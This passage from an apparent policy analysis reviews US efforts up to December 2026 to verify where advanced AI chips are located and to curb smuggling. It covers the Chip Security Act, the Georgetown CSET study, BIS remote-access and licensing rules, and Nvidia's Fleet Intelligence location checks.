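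Public descriptions of the bill's terms also differed. Faisal describes a bill that would make Commerce require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the talks had preserved the choice of methods. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who backs all three measures, described a stricter requirement that every exported chip carry a tag "so we can tell what country it goes to". But the June text covers only data-centre chips and would let Commerce accept an audit instead of a tag.

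### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "Infeasible" is hard to defend for the whole bill, because the committee's text let audits satisfy the requirement and inspectors already carry out audits. The objection is stronger against a universal ping requirement, because the strictest form of the ping test might fail many correctly located chips.

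Some critics doubted that the government would learn much from a chip's location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale", though none of the bill's versions calls for it and several accept a periodic audit. The article's stronger point is that a chip in a Singapore server would have the same location whether it served an American company's regional customers or belonged to a cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. Location verification can't detect remote access. The AI Overwatch Act is meant to address that separately, according to Faisal.

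Companies that sell verification technology answered the industry association in a letter in June 2026. One of them, GeoComply, had already published a paper in February that urged Congress to pass the bill and presented the necessary technology as already existing. These companies understand the technology but would profit from a mandate. Avellar and Grunewald, researchers with no product to sell, also lent support to the one-year deadline. They chose the methods in their guide partly because governments and companies could put them in place in about a year.

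In November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said it could comply with the bill's tracking requirements. Newsroom America summarised the article as saying that Nvidia had called them technically doable, despite the industry's opposition. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is one of the bill's sponsors, and nobody has published a record of the conversation. His account is plausible, however, because Nvidia had by then built location checks into its Fleet Intelligence software. Even if Nvidia believed it could comply, it could still oppose the bill over cost, customer trust or data security.

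### The Georgetown study

In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The paper concludes that the United States could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and that it would improve enforcement. The researchers also warn of significant shortcomings, which they think earlier discussion had neglected.

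CSET researchers compared ping-based verification with physical inspections, other ways of locating a device, inventory software, video inspections and inspections by mail. They judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found ping-based verification and physical inspections the most feasible. CSET recommends using the two together, with a central ping system producing leads for inspectors to follow up. The researchers found ping-based verification more cost-effective than physical inspection and better able to scale in the long term as companies deploy more chips.

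CSET expects the system to help enforcement by generating leads for investigators and raising smugglers' costs, but neither would stop a shipment. Leads are of little use unless someone has the time and authority to pursue them, and BIS has few people for that work. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* similarly questioned whether the original bill's technical controls could substitute for institutional enforcement. CSET would pair the controls with inspections.

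Much of CSET's advice concerns who should be responsible for tracking chips. As a chip passes along the sales chain, each company may assume that another is keeping track of it. CSET wants a single body to know where each chip is supposed to be and to verify its location, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. CSET recommends that an outside operator certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results, because a chip designer in that role would have a conflict of interest in checking on its own customers.

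CSET recommends starting with flexible rules that let each responsible company choose its form of verification while industry tests the options. BIS would then either mandate the best methods or keep the rules flexible. The June amendment partly fits this advice, since it lets Commerce vary the mechanisms by region and company and revisit them later. But it doesn't call for a field trial before the first rule, and it leaves Commerce to decide who would run the checks.

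## What Commerce and Nvidia put into practice by December 2026

While Congress debated a mandate, Commerce already had the power to make location verification a condition of export licences, but it does not appear to have done so. It instead tightened the rules on who may buy or rent advanced chips. Nvidia built location checks into its own software and said on 30 November 2026 that it would require some customers to use them.

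### The government's record on location verification

The plan asked Commerce, the White House science office and the National Security Council to explore location verification with industry. By early December 2026, none of the three appears to have published a request for information, started a pilot, set a technical standard or added a licence condition on the subject. Officials may have explored it privately. Huizenga credited the administration with technical assistance on the Chip Security Act, so some officials had probably thought about how a requirement would work.

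BIS had an obvious chance to add a licence condition in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on sales to China. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, and for comparable or weaker chips. To get this treatment, an exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- the computing power of the product shipped to China and Macau will be no more than half of what US customers have received;
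- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance;
- the chips are not for military use, and no military user will get remote access to them.

The exporter must also describe the physical security at the buyer's site, explain how the buyer screens its customers, and list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

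None of these conditions requires anyone to show, after delivery, that the chips are still at the approved site. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", which could include location checks, though the rule does not mention them.

Ping-based verification would also have been less useful here than in Singapore or Malaysia, because these chips may lawfully be in China. BIS would want to know whether they had moved from an approved company to a military laboratory, perhaps in the same city. An inspection could detect such a move, but a ping-based check only places a chip within a few hundred kilometres.

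### Trackers, prosecutions and new guidance

The government did more on the plan's second recommendation, on enforcement and end-use monitoring. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought were likely to reach China. Such a device can track one delivery until someone finds and removes it, whereas location verification is meant to work for as long as the chip does, with the owner's knowledge.

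In March 2026 prosecutors brought the Super Micro case, alleging that three men used replica servers to fool an inspection. The allegations are relevant to the plan's call for more end-use checks in high-risk countries, because more visits would not have exposed the replicas if the inspectors had only read the serial numbers and never switched the machines on.

BIS next addressed Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, confirming on 31 May 2026 that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap to close. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), when BIS announced in May 2025 that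 it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it left unclear whether parts of the rule that repeated older guidance still applied. That ambiguity may explain the dispute. Location verification would not have caught sales to these subsidiaries, because the chips could be where the seller said they were.

The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act the same month, though that vote alone did not make it law. The bill would give whistleblowers who report export violations a share of the resulting fines. This could bring tips to BIS from inside the resellers and server builders that the bureau struggles to observe.

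In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, which would have made it harder for those companies to buy through related firms. It suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### The remote access rule

The largest change came on 19 November 2026, when BIS published an interim final rule on remote access. Such a rule binds companies at once, while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. (A presidential order replaced the term "artificial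 intelligence" with "Super Intelligence.") The National Security Council, one of the three bodies the plan named for location verification, was therefore active on chip controls but chose licensing.

Until then, export law mostly did not cover renting out computing power. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

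The rule now requires a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they are for a data centre that will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the duty by splitting a customer's work between them. The duty also applies if an operator takes on such a customer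 after the chips have arrived.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Companies headquartered in the US or with a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

The provisions apply from different dates:

- Both licence requirements took effect on 19 November 2026.
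- Some shipments already on their way have a 30-day grace period.
- Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including who owns them. Neither its opening summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes describes a duty to verify where chips are.

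That emphasis makes sense, because a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia holds 1,000 H200s and rents 700 to a Chinese company's subsidiary, which keeps it under the threshold. If it rents the same customer another 100, it goes over and needs a licence. All 1,000 chips would still respond to a landmark server as quickly as before, because the customer uses them over the network and none of them has moved. To detect the change, BIS would need the operator's contracts and usage records, and would have to find out who owned the customer.

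Location checks could still help BIS enforce the rule. Its threshold depends on how much computing power a data centre supplies, and an operator might hide some chips or claim they are at an unconnected site. Knowing which building each chip is in would make such a claim harder to sustain.

### What Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia's software is mainly a maintenance tool, which Nvidia describes as monitoring the inventory, integrity and health of a customer's chips. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. Nvidia says the agent records the chips' power use, temperature, memory, errors and how busy they are, as well as the state of the processor, disks and network. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* shows that it also lists the versions of the operating system and other software.

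The agent sends this data to a service that Nvidia hosts. The service includes an integrity check that uses cryptography to compare a chip with reference values for a genuine, unaltered one. This lets the service recognise a chip without relying on a serial-number sticker.

The service estimates location from the server's data and the delay in its communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This is a form of ping-based verification, so the result is hard to fake only if the chip signs the timed reply.

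CSET found that location checks were accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or China, but it might not distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in a Malaysian data centre just across the strait.

The operator sees the results on a dashboard, either for all its chips together, for each site, or for a single machine. TechSpot notes that the dashboard runs on Nvidia's cloud platform, so Nvidia also hosts the data. The government does not appear to see the data directly. Nvidia said in its November announcement that the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits", which suggests the customer produces the evidence when BIS asks. CSET had recommended that an outside operator, not the chip designer,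 run location checks.

An owner can switch the reporting off, because the agent is software on the owner's server and has an offline mode that writes data to local files. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* reports that Nvidia also published the agent's code so that operators can examine what it collects. These features answer some of the fears about backdoors that Nvidia's security chief addressed in August 2025. They also let a smuggler remove the agent, which leaves Nvidia with a missing response and no location.

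### From optional tool to requirement

Nvidia presented the software in December 2025 as an ["opt-in, customer-installed service"]. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, said that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that a smuggler would not opt in. Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, free, for its three most recent generations of data-centre chips.

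Nvidia then reportedly began requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). This gave companies that valued their partner status a reason to comply, but it might not have deterred a company set up to smuggle chips.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further and said it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States. It also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery and was creating the post of chief compliance officer. Martin noted that the changes would matter most to Nvidia's partners with business in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, which the remote access rule also covers.

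Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips at the time. That is a third of the 300,000 H20s that Nvidia ordered from TSMC in July 2025 alone, and less than CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024. Customers who signed up while the tool was optional were probably not the ones investigators most wanted to watch.

The new requirement could improve on this because it covers the kind of front cloud company that worried CNAS. It may not cover shell companies that buy from resellers, since a shell company doesn't have to be a cloud company.

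Much depends on details that Nvidia left out of its announcement:

- when the requirement starts;
- what happens to a neocloud that refuses, or whose chips fail a check or stop responding;
- which companies count as neoclouds;
- whether the requirement covers chips that Nvidia has already sold, or that customers bought through resellers;
- how often customers must verify their chips, and whether BIS receives the results without asking for them.

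The requirement is Nvidia's own policy. If Nvidia writes it into sales contracts, customers will owe the duty to Nvidia, which could relax it later. The announcement does not commit competitors such as AMD to do the same.

### Huang's testimony on smuggling

The announcement came just before Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Lawmakers were investigating Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. House members questioned him in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America's AI Advantage* hearing. The timing suggests that Nvidia wanted a remedy to show lawmakers.

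Huang told senators that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. In a prepared statement, he said the company had not knowingly sold advanced chips to firms that diverted them to China (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

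Both claims could be true, but Fleet Intelligence may make it harder for Nvidia to claim ignorance in future. If a customer's chips repeatedly fail a location check on a service Nvidia hosts, Nvidia will have a warning sign in its own records.

In his opening remarks, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, treated smuggling and remote access as parts of the same problem (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

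### The two recommendations and what followed

Commerce does not appear to have announced the joint effort with intelligence officials described in the plan's second recommendation. Several of the measures below served the same purpose, although the plan did not necessarily prompt them.

| Recommendation | What followed by early December 2026 | Who acted | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore location verification | No public request for information, pilot, standard or licence condition | Commerce, White House science office, National Security Council | No |
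| Explore location verification | Fleet Intelligence, optional from its launch | Nvidia | No |
| Explore location verification | Fleet Intelligence requirement for non-US neoclouds, with no start date | Nvidia | No, company policy |
| Explore location verification | Chip Security Act, awaiting a final defence bill | Congress | Not yet law |
| Expand enforcement and end-use monitoring | Tracking devices in selected shipments | US authorities | Not applicable, an investigative method |
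| Expand enforcement and end-use monitoring | Security and customer checks for H200-class sales to China | BIS | Yes, for exporters seeking case-by-case review |
| Expand enforcement and end-use monitoring | Super Micro indictment | US prosecutors | Enforces existing law |
| Expand enforcement and end-use monitoring | Guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | BIS | Explains a binding licence requirement |
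| Expand enforcement and end-use monitoring | Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, passed by the Senate | Senate | Not on the Senate's vote alone |
| Expand enforcement and end-use monitoring | Licences for remote access and for exports to five more countries | BIS, at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
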